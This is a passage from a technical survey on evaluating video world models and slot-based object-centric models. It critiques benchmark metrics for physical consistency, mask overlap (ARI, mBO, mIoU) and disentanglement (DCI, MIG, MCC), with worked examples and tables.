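HY-WorldPlay has the best consistency score but never continued a process. A frozen scene easily passes the consistency check, so that score means little without the progress score. In the rarer cases where a camera-controlled model did continue the process, it tended not to follow the camera commands. During a rocket launch, the user kept steering right, but the view tilted up to follow the rocket. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because much of the footage with a moving camera is rendered from static scenes.

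They also ran Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro on the same kind of task with nothing hidden. The process progressed in 84.6% of these videos, and the success rate was 46.2%. With the view interrupted, those figures fell to 17.4% and 12.4%. The two models can usually generate the process, but they usually fail to continue it out of sight.

The success rates in the table probably include some failures to follow instructions, although Ma and colleagues describe excluding videos in which the process never started or the object never went out of view. CogVideoX 1.5 hid the object in only 22% of its videos, about 50 of 225, so even one success would give a rate of 2% after the exclusion, not the 0.5% in the table. The correction is modest for Veo 3, the best model. It must have followed both instructions in at least 70% of its videos, so its success rate among those is at most about 12.5%.

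### One physical concept per test

If a clip involves gravity, friction and a collision at once, a failure does not show which of them the model got wrong. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds each test around one concept. Its first part has 469 videos, 425 simulated and 44 real, and covers motion, object permanence, support, and change of apparent size with distance. The model receives the opening frames and continues the clip.

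SAM 2 tracks each object from a box in the first frame. The tester then computes *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where the generated and true masks overlap divided by the area covered by at least one of them, and averages it over frames. A perfect score is 1. A red agent drawn half a cell out of place scores 1/3, and one drawn a full cell out of place scores 0, the same as a missing agent.

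Upadhyay and colleagues ran this part on five models from NVIDIA's Cosmos family, whose average scores on the simulated videos ranged from 0.26 to 0.45. The lowest and highest scores came from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.26 over 121 frames and 0.45 over 33, so scores for clips of different lengths are not comparable. Scores also vary widely within a concept. On object permanence, Cosmos-2.5 scored 0.74 when an object passed behind thin columns and 0.10 when it passed behind a wall.

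The second part measures physical constants in 279 videos. A checkerboard in the real scenes fixes the camera's position, and the object moves in a plane at a known distance, so the tester can convert the centre of its mask into a position in metres. A quadratic curve fitted to those positions gives the acceleration a. In the gravity tests, a should be 9.81 m/s². For a block sliding down a ramp at angle θ, the friction coefficient is

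$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}$$

For a steel ball sinking through a liquid, the tester fits a straight line instead, and the ball's steady speed gives the viscosity. The method returned 9.78 ± 0.38 m/s² on the real recordings of falling objects, so it works on real video.

The 11 models tested on this part did much worse. The best average for free fall from real footage was 8.9 m/s², from the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos-2, but its spread was 4.8, and it averaged only 4.3 on simulated footage. Cosmos-2.5 averaged 4.8 on real footage and 10.5 on simulated footage. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that models perform similarly on both kinds of footage, but these differences suggest that an average near 9.8 can be partly luck.

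Generators that start from a single image produced even lower accelerations in simulated free fall, with 0.9 m/s² for HunyuanVideo and 1.2 m/s² for Wan 2.2. Some of the shortfall may be due to slow motion, since a single image does not determine the playback speed. Measured acceleration is proportional to the square of that speed, so a correct fall shown at half speed measures as 2.45 m/s².

### Perspective and 3D motion

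*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) checks the geometry of generated videos, so it doesn't need a true video for comparison. Its benchmark, PDI-Bench, has 15 real clips and 168 generated ones, made by giving 28 prompts to each of six generators. One network finds the object named in the prompt, SAM 2 masks it, MegaSaM estimates depth and camera movement, and CoTracker3 follows points on its surface. Together, their outputs give estimated 3D positions.

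The first check concerns size. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at depth Z appears h = fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the focal length. The product h × Z should therefore stay constant for a rigid object. The error in frame t is its departure, on a log scale, from the typical value in the first five frames:

$$\epsilon_{\text{scale}}(t) = \left|\ln(h_t Z_t) - \underset{k\le 5}{\text{median}}\,\ln(h_k Z_k)\right|$$

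If a truck drives to twice its starting distance but its height in the image shrinks only to three quarters of its starting value, the product of distance and image height rises by half, and the error is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The motion check follows the object's centre in 3D and penalises abrupt acceleration and sudden changes of direction. The rigidity check takes pairs of points on the object and measures how unevenly the distances between them change. The final score weights size and motion at 0.4 each and rigidity at 0.2, and lower scores are better.

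| Source of video | Total | Size | Motion | Rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real clips | 0.121 | 0.066 | 0.176 | 0.118 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.242 | 0.230 | 0.206 | 0.339 |
| CogVideoX-3 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.203 | 0.207 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.452 | 0.751 | 0.227 | 0.305 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.560 | 0.932 | 0.210 | 0.515 |
| Sora | 0.826 | 1.675 | 0.271 | 0.235 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.883 | 1.847 | 0.252 | 0.216 |

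Real clips do not score zero, so some of every generator's score comes from noise in the measuring tools and ordinary motion that the formulas penalise. Most of the differences between generators come from size errors, and a few very bad clips account for much of the gap. Sora's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 1.48, which overlaps every other generator's interval.

Seven computer-vision experts rated 105 of the clips and ranked the models in the same order. This is limited evidence of agreement because the experts' scores for Seedance and CogVideoX-3 differed by only 0.01 on a ten-point scale, as did their scores for Veo and Wan.

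### Mistakes by trackers and model judges

When a tracker loses an object, the metric counts the loss as the generator's error. HunyuanVideo had the best PDI-Bench score of any generator for objects moving straight towards or away from the camera, and the worst when something partly hid the object. Its average size error in the partly hidden cases was 5.38, which corresponds to a roughly 200-fold change in h × Z. A visible car is unlikely to change that much, so a collapsed mask or a failed depth estimate is a more likely cause. The formula replaces a height of zero with a tiny constant, so a frame without a mask can produce a huge error, whether the generator erased the car or SAM 2 lost it behind a post.

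A tool failure can also improve a model's score. If none of the three methods for measuring rigidity can run, PDI-Bench records a rigidity error of zero, which is a perfect score. Wu and colleagues screen the masks, tracks and 3D reconstructions before scoring, but a vision-language model does part of the screening.

Upadhyay and colleagues found that SAM 2's masks overlapped with hand-drawn ones at an IoU of 0.94, but they measured this on real videos. The tracker may do worse on generated videos, where objects can melt, split or merge. Comparing its masks with hand-drawn ones on a sample of generated frames would test this directly. WFM-Eval computes all four of its error counts from positions detected by a single model, Molmo, so Molmo's biases affect every count.

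Vision-language judges also make errors. Khose and colleagues tested six of them on whether a robot had completed its task, using 468 samples with human labels. The best judge matched the human labels 74.4% of the time. Some judges passed too many videos and others failed too many, and combining them did not cancel the biases.

Ma and colleagues checked Gemini against three human annotators on 180 videos. Gemini agreed with a given annotator 79.5% of the time on whether the process had continued out of sight, and the annotators agreed with one another 74.7% of the time. But progress was rare, so a judge that always answered no would also agree often. Averaging the agreement rates on positive and negative cases corrects for this and puts chance level at 0.5. On this measure, Gemini scores 0.64 and the annotators 0.62. These judgments are too noisy to separate Veo 3's 8.7% from Sora 2 Pro's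 8.1%, but noise is unlikely to explain a drop in progress from 84.6% to 17.4%.

### Other futures and familiar scenes

Comparing a generated video with one recording is fair only if the input determines what happens next. Quevedo and colleagues argue that it does for their model, which receives the robot's full sequence of actions. Upadhyay and colleagues design their scenes to have only one continuation, but collisions magnify small errors. The Cosmos models scored between 0.14 and 0.28 on scenes of two objects thrown at each other, but a model with the right physics could also score badly if its estimate of the starting speeds was slightly wrong.

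Khose's and Fan's robot tests have a bigger problem because the image and instruction their generators typically receive don't specify, for example, whether the arm should reach around the left or right of a bowl. Either route may complete the task, but the tests count the one that differs from the recording as an error.

Constraint checks such as PDI-Bench accept any plausible future, so they miss some wrong ones. If the red and blue agents swap moves, both still keep their shape and follow smooth paths, so the size and rigidity checks find no error.

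A model can also pass by reproducing what usually happens in similar clips. The Cosmos models handled a ball rolling down a ramp well but had more trouble when it met a block at the bottom. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each event occurs in training video. The same problem appears with unusual materials. In their tests, real honey was more than ten times as viscous as glycerine, but honey was the more viscous of the two in only 52% of comparisons between clips from Cosmos-2.5. The opening frames already showed the ball sinking through the liquid at its steady speed, so continuing at that speed would have given the right order.

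### What the output implies about the latent state

A model that passes had enough information to draw the object correctly in the tested scenes, but the result does not show how the model stores that information. A grid model that merges red and green in one factor could pass every test in this section, and so could a model with one undivided state. Passing Stevo-Bench is stronger evidence than passing a test with the object in full view, because no earlier frame shows the half-melted butter that should appear once the cardboard is gone. But a model might still pass without tracking the hidden butter, either by computing its condition only when it has to be drawn or by drawing a typical half-melted piece.

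An object can fail the check because the latent state lost it, the decoder did not draw it, or the tracker or judge made a mistake. The tester can narrow down the cause by running the same tracker on the true video after encoding and decoding it, as in the ceiling test for prediction error. If the tracker still finds the object, the encoder, decoder and tracker can all handle it in that scene, so the prediction step is the most likely cause.

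## Comparing slot masks with object masks

If a model has slots, a tester can examine its latent state as well as the video it generates. The usual test turns each slot into a mask and measures how closely the masks match the objects' true outlines.

### How a slot yields a mask

To get masks with sharp edges, the tester assigns each image location to the slot with the largest share of it. In recent models the locations are patches about 14 to 16 pixels wide, so the masks of small objects are blocky. Many decoders also compute how much each slot contributes to each location, which gives a second set of masks.

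The decoder's masks and slot attention's masks can score very differently. *SPOT* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2023) trained slot models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and scored both sets of masks with FG-ARI, which runs from about 0 for chance to 100 for a perfect match. In the basic version, the decoder's masks scored 32.3 and slot attention's 29.5. In a version whose encoder had learned from an earlier model's masks, the decoder's masks scored 22.5 and slot attention's 34.4. A mask score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which masks it describes. Only the decoder's masks exist for frames that a model predicts in a rollout, since slot attention needs an image to work on.

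### Four scores

The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) comes from statistics, where it compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups. Here the items are pixels, and the groups are the true objects on one side and the slots on the other. The score counts pairs of pixels that share both an object and a slot. Suppose object i has a_i pixels, slot j has b_j pixels, n_ij pixels belong to both, and the image has N pixels. Then

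$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{N}{2}}$$

E is the expected number of such pairs if the pixels were assigned to slots at random, with every slot keeping its size. A perfect match scores 1 and a random one about 0, though papers usually multiply the score by 100. Since the score depends only on which pixels are grouped together, it does not matter which slot holds which object. *FG-ARI* (foreground ARI) is the same calculation without the background pixels.

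The other two scores use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure from the tracking tests. *Mean best overlap* (mBO) finds the slot mask S_j that best fits each of the M true masks G_i and averages the results. *Mean intersection over union* (mIoU) first pairs slots with objects one to one, choosing the pairing π with the highest total:

$$\text{mBO}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j\,\text{IoU}(G_i,S_j),\qquad \text{mIoU}=\frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{IoU}(G_i,S_{\pi(i)})$$

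The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying every possibility. The table shows the calculation of all four scores for the 8 by 8 grid with four agents.

| What the slots hold | ARI | FG-ARI | mBO | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent each, plus one slot for the floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red with green, blue with purple, and the floor | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half an agent each, plus one slot for the floor | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
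| A quarter of the picture each, with one agent in every quarter | 0.002 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Everything in one slot | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The floor fills 60 of the 64 cells, so ARI hardly changes when the agents merge. FG-ARI leaves out the background for this reason, but it gives a perfect score to a model that cuts every picture into quarters, as long as each agent is in a different quarter. mBO gives those loose masks a low score, although it doesn't distinguish merged agents from halved ones. mIoU does, because it matches each slot to at most one agent.

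FG-ARI also depends heavily on object size. An object with ten times as many pixels contributes about a hundred times as many pixel pairs, so a model that segments a nearby bus correctly can miss a distant pedestrian with almost no drop in its score. mBO and mIoU weight every object equally.

### Pictures with one object

When an image contains one object, every pair of foreground pixels belongs to that object. The sum over objects then equals the total number of pairs, so E equals the actual count and the numerator of FG-ARI is zero for any masks. If a single mask covers the whole image, the denominator is also zero, and the score is 1 by convention. If the object's pixels are split between two slots, the denominator is positive and the score is 0, even if the second slot contains only one of those pixels.

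Kakogeorgiou and colleagues scored a "model" that assigns every pixel to one mask on Pascal, a set of photographs that often show only one or a few prominent objects. Its FG-ARI was 49.9, twice the 24.8 of the best trained model, but its mBO was only 19.1, against 48.3 for SPOT. A single mask gets an FG-ARI of 100 on pictures with one annotated object and 0 on all others, so the 49.9 suggests that about half of the test pictures have only one.

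Other fixed patterns also score well. On COCO, dividing every picture into seven blocks scored 22.7 on FG-ARI, compared with 21.4 for the original slot attention model. Their mBO scores were also close, at 16.8 and 17.2. Fixed patterns are a baseline for slot masks, as copying the last frame is for prediction error. A slot model that does not clearly beat them has not shown that it finds objects.

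Kakogeorgiou and colleagues conclude that researchers should rely more on mBO and mIoU. They compared SPOT's standard decoder with a simpler one, which raised FG-ARI from 37.8 to 42.5 but lowered mBO from 34.7 to 28.4. In their example images, the simpler decoder split a bear and a dog into parts and mixed a horse with its rider. Their argument is sound, though SPOT also did best on the scores they prefer.

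mBO has a variant that can mislead in a different way. The class-level form merges the true masks of all objects of one kind, so a single slot for three cars counts as correct. SPOT scored 44.3 on this form and 34.7 on the form with separate objects. Larger masks are easier to match, which explains part of the gap, but for a planner that has to steer one car, only the lower figure is relevant.

### Single frames and whole clips

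Tests on video can score each frame separately and average the scores, or treat the clip as one large picture in which every object and every slot keeps its label. Suppose the four grid agents each have a perfect mask in every frame, but the slots holding the red and purple agents swap halfway through. The per-frame FG-ARI is 1, but over the whole clip FG-ARI, mBO and mIoU all fall to 0.67.

Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, introduced SlotContrast, which trains each slot to resemble itself in the next frame and differ from all other slots. Their results on MOVi-C, a set of 24-frame simulated clips of household objects, show how much the choice matters:

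| Model | FG-ARI per frame | FG-ARI over the clip | mBO over the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE | 51.9 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| Feature reconstruction only | 64.0 | 49.7 | 27.4 |
| VideoSAUR | 75.5 | 64.8 | 38.9 |
| SlotContrast | 75.1 | 69.3 | 32.7 |

VideoSAUR is slightly ahead on single frames, and SlotContrast is clearly ahead over the whole clip. The drop from the first column to the second roughly measures how often slots switch objects, and it is smallest for SlotContrast. VideoSAUR has the higher mBO, so its masks fit the objects more tightly even though its slots switch objects more often.

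Manasyan and colleagues also tested whether more consistent slots are easier to predict. They trained a dynamics network on slots from the first 14 frames, had it predict the slots for the next 10, and compared the decoded masks with the true future masks. On MOVi-C, FG-ARI was 63.8 with SlotContrast's more consistent slots and 50.7 with slots trained on feature reconstruction alone, though mBO was about the same. On MOVi-E, which has more objects and a moving camera, FG-ARI was nearly identical, at 70.5 and 70.6.

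Occlusion is a common cause of swaps. In *TSA*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that, in most video slot models, every slot updates and contributes to the decoded picture at every frame. When a capsized kayak hides the kayaker, the kayaker's slot has no pixels to attend to, and competition between slots pushes it onto the hull. By the time the kayaker reappears, the slot's contents have changed, and a different slot attends to the kayaker. The researchers add a learned score for each slot, which is used to freeze the slot and exclude it from the decoder while its object is out of sight.

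A hidden object has no true mask, so mask scores can detect this drift only after the object returns. When Manasyan and colleagues scored only the objects that pass through a full occlusion, SlotContrast reached 21% mBO and feature reconstruction reached 16%, both far below their scores for all objects.

Nguyen and colleagues add two scores from multi-object tracking. *IDF1* pairs each object with one slot for the whole clip and measures how often that pairing holds. *HOTA* combines how well the masks find the objects with how consistently the same slot follows the same object. For the swap between red and purple, IDF1 is 0.75 and HOTA is 0.82. Like the clip-level versions of FG-ARI and mBO, neither score depends on the order of the frames. Slots that swap agents at every frame therefore score the same as slots that swap once in the middle, and a single swap after the first tenth of the clip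 lowers the scores much less (FG-ARI 0.88). Counting the frames at which an agent changes slot would distinguish repeated swaps from a single one.

### Too few slots and too many

In most slot models, the engineer fixes the number of slots before training. Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, point out that ARI can be equally low for a model that merges objects and one that splits them. They separate the two errors with a precision score (ARP) and a recall score (ARR). ARP is the share of pixel pairs in the same slot that belong to the same object, and ARR is the share of pixel pairs in the same object that are in the same slot, both corrected for chance. ARI is their harmonic mean. On the grid, counting only the agents' pixels, merging the agents in pairs gives an ARP of 0.33 and an ARR of 1, while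 splitting each agent evenly between two slots gives an ARP of 1 and an ARR of 0.43.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained and tested 225 combinations of slot numbers on CLEVR, a dataset of simulated scenes of simple solids that need at most 11 slots. With too many slots in training, ARP stayed high but ARR fell because the models split objects into parts, such as the faces of a cube. With far too few, both scores fell, which suggests that the models merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots after training did not fix either problem. But a model trained with about the right number performed well with extra slots at test time. Two other slot models showed the same pattern on other image and video datasets.

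Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to the right number of slots. Across the CLEVR models, PSNR had a correlation of 0.88 with ARP but only 0.45 with ARI. A model with surplus slots can reconstruct the image well while splitting objects across slots, so choosing the number of slots by pixel error tends to favour too many. Training the model to render the scene from a new viewpoint made it much less sensitive to the number of slots. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that splitting an object then brings no advantage, because its parts move together when the camera moves.

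In video, a surplus slot can also move from one object to part of another. SlotContrast partly avoids this by leaving unneeded slots inactive, although it still uses two or three for the background. On MOVi-E it has only 15 slots for scenes with up to 23 objects, so in the fullest scenes some objects must share a slot or go without one. Its clip-level FG-ARI is still 82.9, so a high score does not mean that each object has its own slot. Varying the number of slots or factors is a useful check for any factored model, and Wang, Shi and colleagues did this for their grid model.

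### Whether a mask shows what its slot encodes

A mask shows which part of the picture a slot is responsible for, but not what information the slot's vector contains. Slot 1 might cover the red agent exactly and also hold the green agent's position, which helps to predict when green will block red. Or slot 2 might hold red's heading. The masks would look perfect in both cases, but a planner that edited slot 1 would get unexpected results.

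*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) compared ARI with a score for how well the latent state separates objects. That score is 100% if each object's properties, such as colour and position, can be predicted from a single slot that serves no other object. The prediction method allows for slots that change order between images. On Multi-dSprites, which contains pictures of flat coloured shapes, the two scores ranked trained models very differently. GENESIS scored 90% for separation and 85% for ARI. When it was trained without its usual penalty on the latent state, separation fell to 64% and ARI rose to 96%.

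The original MONet had an ARI of 95% but a separation of 52%. A separate attention network produces its masks and the decoder uses them directly, so the slots need not encode the masks accurately. When the decoder had to produce the masks from the slots, separation rose to 75% and ARI fell to 80%.

Both scores improved together during training, so ARI distinguishes an untrained model from a trained one. Among the eight trained versions on Multi-dSprites, the rank correlation between the two scores' published averages is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from no relation with so few models. On a set of 3D scenes, ARI was between 90% and 93% for every model, while separation ranged from 40% to 50%.

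There is also good evidence in favour of masks. *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (Dittadi, Papa and colleagues, 2022) trained four kinds of slot model on five sets of simulated images, with ten runs of each. Small networks predicted each object's properties from the slot matched to it. Runs with a higher ARI gave more accurate predictions on every dataset and for every property. Two scores that, like mBO, are based on best overlap were much less reliable indicators of accuracy, which partly defends ARI against the criticism from SPOT.

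Dittadi and colleagues tested whether an object's properties are present in its slot, while Dang-Nhu tested whether they are present there and nowhere else. A slot that holds everything about one object and a good deal about another passes the first test but fails the second. The range of models also matters, because a correlation across runs that include many failures can vanish among models that all work reasonably well.

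### Scoring masks and answers together

In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) tested slots on a harder task, answering questions about images. They trained a language model to answer the questions from each model's slots and measured its accuracy on established question sets. Across four slot models built on the same image network, the rank correlation between mask overlap (mIoU) and accuracy was −0.2. FT-DINOSAUR had the highest mIoU of the four but the lowest accuracy.

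This is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. FT-DINOSAUR alone makes the correlation negative, since the other three models rank in the same order on both measures. Singh and colleagues suggest that FT-DINOSAUR's image network lost some general ability when its developers retrained it on COCO. For eight models on a second question set, they report positive correlations of 0.35 and 0.50, depending on the language model, but the scores in their table give about −0.26 and −0.29. With so few models, none of these values is reliably different from zero.

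Their proposed remedy is a joint score, *attribution-aware grounded accuracy* (AwGA). Each question comes with a true mask G of the K objects needed to answer it. The tester computes how strongly the answer depends on each slot, using the gradient of the output with respect to that slot, and takes the K slots with the most influence. The score is the overlap between the combined mask of those slots and G, and it counts only if the answer is correct:

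$$\text{AwGA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i=y_i)\;\text{IoU}\big(\text{top-}K\text{ slot masks}_i,\;G_i\big)$$

Here N is the number of questions, y the correct answer and ŷ the model's answer. A model scores badly if it answers correctly from the wrong slot, or if it spreads an object over several slots. Five of the eight models show the pattern, with all scores in per cent:

| Model | mIoU | Correct answers | AwGA |
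|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.09 | 61.05 | 13.25 |
| mFRESA | 56.92 | 67.58 | 13.91 |
| SPOT | 53.76 | 64.08 | 12.81 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 47.99 | 66.27 | 11.92 |
| StableLSD | 47.94 | 64.64 | 11.49 |

Dividing AwGA by accuracy gives the average overlap on correctly answered questions, which is 18% to 22% for all eight models. Without the step that selects the most influential slots, the same calculation gives 49% to 60%. So the language model often seems to draw on slots that don't cover the relevant objects, or the gradients are a poor guide to which slots it uses. A different attribution method lowered every AwGA score by about a third. The ranking of models changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two methods over six models, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores.

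Even those comparisons are uncertain, because the scores of all eight models lie within 2.5 points of one another and each comes from a single training run. FT-DINOSAUR scores 13.25 in one of the paper's tables and 12.81 in another, and the lower score would put it level with SPOT. Singh and colleagues built the highest-scoring model, mFRESA, themselves. The test needs questions with object masks, and training the language model takes about a day on eight graphics processors for each slot model. The test covers only still images, so it cannot show whether the slot used for a correct answer follows the same object from frame to frame.

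## Disentanglement scores and probes

Even a perfect mask does not show what a slot's vector contains. A tester can train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a known quantity, such as the red agent's column, from the frozen world model's latent state. If the probe is accurate on new frames, the latent state carries information about red's column. *Disentanglement scores* add the requirement that each factor carry information about only one entity. Training alone does not guarantee this. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that disentanglement is impossible to guarantee without labels or built-in assumptions about the model and the data.

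Papers on disentanglement often use "factor" for the true quantity, such as an agent's colour, and "latent" or "neuron" for the model's numbers, the reverse of the usage in work on slots.

### From probes to DCI

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) defines three scores, called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The tester needs frames with known true quantities, usually simulated ones, and trains one probe per quantity with all the factors as input. The tester then measures how much each probe relies on each input. For a linear probe, this can be the size of the weights. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is how much each input helps to reduce the error. Since a slot is a vector, the tester sums the importances over its entries, and also over the quantities that describe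 each agent. This gives a table in which R_ij is the importance of factor i for entity j.

*Disentanglement* reads the table by rows. With V entities,

$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}},\qquad D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{V}P_{ij}\log_V P_{ij}$$

D_i is 1 if factor i matters for one entity only and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is the average over factors, weighted by each factor's share of the total importance. *Completeness* does the same by columns. With U factors,

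$$Q_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}},\qquad C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{U}Q_{ij}\log_U Q_{ij}$$

C_j is 1 if a single factor is enough to predict entity j. *Informativeness* is how well the probes predict. Some papers report it as an error, where lower is better, and others as an accuracy.

Take a scene with two agents and two factors:

| | Red's position | Green's position |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
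| Factor 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In a two-agent scene, a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) are both about 0.53, even though each factor is mostly about one agent. The logarithm penalizes small leaks heavily, and even a 99/1 split scores only 0.92. The number of entities sets the base of the logarithm, so scores from scenes with different numbers of entities are not comparable. With four agents and the same 10% leak from each factor to one other agent, D would be 0.77.

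For the four grid agents, the formulas give these scores:

| What the factors hold | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| One agent each | 1 | 1 |
| Red with green, blue with purple, two factors empty | 0.50 | 1 |
| All four agents in one factor, three empty | 0 | 1 |
| Half of an agent's information each, eight factors | 1 | 0.67 |

Completeness is perfect in the second row because a probe needs only one factor to find red's position, even though that factor also holds green's position. Racah and Chandar (2020), in *Slot Contrastive Networks*, found a similar pattern in a real model. Averaged over Atari games, the slots of the world model C-SWM scored 0.30 on a version of completeness and 0.04 on a version of disentanglement, which suggests that several objects shared slots.

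Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) depend only on the relative sizes of the importances. If each factor carried only weak information about a different agent, both scores would be perfect even though no probe could locate the agents accurately. D and C are therefore hard to interpret without the informativeness score.

### Three other scores

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) works with individual numbers in the latent state. For each true quantity, the tester estimates how many bits of information each number contains about it, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides by the entropy of the quantity. MIG is the average of these results over all quantities. Like completeness, it rewards storing each quantity in exactly one number but does not penalize storing several quantities in the same number, so a number that encodes both red's column and green's column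 earns the full gap for each.

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs each true quantity Z_i with a different number in the latent state and averages the strength of the correlations. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) gives the formula for N quantities and N numbers:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\text{Corr}(Z_i,\hat Z_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on recovering true variables from data and found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on the R² of a probe and two on DCI. MCC rewards a one-to-one, straight-line relationship, so it penalises some harmless codes. For example, a model might store an agent's heading as a sine and a cosine, which together determine the angle, but neither correlates perfectly with it. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of values encoding each quantity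 from two to ten, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although every quantity remained fully recoverable and disentanglement stayed near 1.

The FactorVAE score requires a simulator that can hold one quantity fixed. The tester generates a batch of frames in which red's column is fixed and everything else varies, encodes them, and finds the number that varies least relative to its usual spread. Each batch counts as one vote that this number represents red's column. After many batches, the tester assigns each number to the quantity it received most votes for, and the score is the share of votes that fit this assignment. A number that mixes red's and green's columns keeps changing when only red's is fixed, so the score rewards numbers that respond to one quantity alone. The score does not penalise a model that stores red's column twice, because votes for either copy fit the assignment. The need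 to fix quantities is one reason Dang-Nhu prefers scores based on importances.

### Matching slots to entities first

An importance table makes sense only if each factor plays the same role in every frame. Slots have no fixed order, so slot 1 can hold different things in different frames, and a probe trained on it would learn an average of them.

Dang-Nhu's solution is to learn the probe and the order together. If v_j is the list of true quantities for image j, z_j its slots, f the probe and π_j an ordering of the slots, the aim is to solve

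$$\min_{f,\,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert v_j-f(\pi_j(z_j))\right\rVert^2$$

The algorithm alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Fit a linear probe from the slots, in their current order, to the true quantities.
2. For each image, try every order of the slots and keep the one with the smallest error.
3. Repeat both steps, 100 times for the flat shapes of Multi-dSprites and 20 times for 3D scenes.
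4. Fit a random forest to the reordered slots and take the importances from it.

From a bad starting point, the alternation can settle on a poor solution. Dang-Nhu therefore runs it separately on groups of 5,000 similar images, in which each object's colour, position and so on stay close to those of one starting scene, and averages the scores over the groups. The table shows object-level disentanglement on Multi-dSprites, in per cent, with and without each part:

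| Model | Groups and matching | Groups only | Matching only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESIS | 90 | 89 | 61 | 33 |
| MONet, decoder masks | 75 | 40 | 64 | 24 |
| IODINE | 70 | 32 | 66 | 26 |
| MONet, attention masks | 52 | 30 | 57 | 22 |

Without either part, all four models appear to mix objects badly, and the two versions of MONet score nearly the same. GENESIS benefits little from matching within a group, so its slots must already be in a consistent order for similar images.

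The algorithm found the same slot order as comparing masks in 62% of images. Five slots have 120 possible orders, so chance agreement is 0.83%. Trying every order is feasible only for a few slots, because 15 slots have about 1.3 trillion orders. If each entity's probe used only its own slot, the total error would be a sum over slot-entity pairs, and the Hungarian algorithm could find the best order quickly. But Dang-Nhu's probe uses all the slots for every quantity, because the DCI table needs an importance for every pair.

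The algorithm uses the true values to choose each order, so it can also make random slots look somewhat informative. Running the whole procedure, including the matching, on an untrained network would measure this effect.

Matching slots to agents separately in each video frame hides swaps, as it does for mask scores. Suppose the tester instead keeps one matching for the whole clip, and the red and purple agents swap slots halfway through. If the probes then rely equally on both slots for both agents, disentanglement and completeness each drop to 0.75. Wang, Shi and colleagues also use DCI to score correspondence in their grid model.

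### Object-level and property-level scores

The importance table from this procedure has a row for every entry of every slot and a column for every property of every object. Dang-Nhu summarises it in two ways. The *object-level* scores sum over the entries of each slot and the properties of each object, as in the grid examples. The *property-level* scores sum over slots and objects instead, and so test whether, for example, the third entry holds horizontal position in every slot. This consistency would let a planner move any object by the same edit.

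Object-level and property-level scores can differ considerably. On Multi-dSprites, GENESIS scored 90% for object-level disentanglement but 72% at the property level. Its property-level completeness was 60%, with about 90% for each colour channel but 34% for horizontal position and 33% for vertical position. Dang-Nhu also proved that disentanglement over the full table is at least the sum of the object-level and property-level scores minus one, and that the same holds for completeness. This lower bound is high only when both scores are high. For GENESIS's disentanglement, it is 62%.

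On 3D scenes with six objects, GENESIS scored only 50% for object-level disentanglement and 52% for completeness. Dang-Nhu considers 50% decent and says for reference that an object spread evenly over two of six slots would score 57%. The formula gives 61% (1 − log₆ 2) for six slots and 57% for five. By the same formula, a completeness of 52% corresponds to an even spread over about 2.4 slots. With that spread, a planner that edited one slot would miss more than half of what the model stores about the object.

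Dang-Nhu also sets any importance below 3% of the largest in its column to zero, so small leaks don't affect the scores. The object-level scores leave out the background slot, although in GENESIS that slot contained information about all the objects. Dang-Nhu considers this fair because the background's outline is the negative of the objects' outlines. But if a planner moved red by editing red's slot, the background slot would still encode red's old position.

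### Two flaws and two replacements

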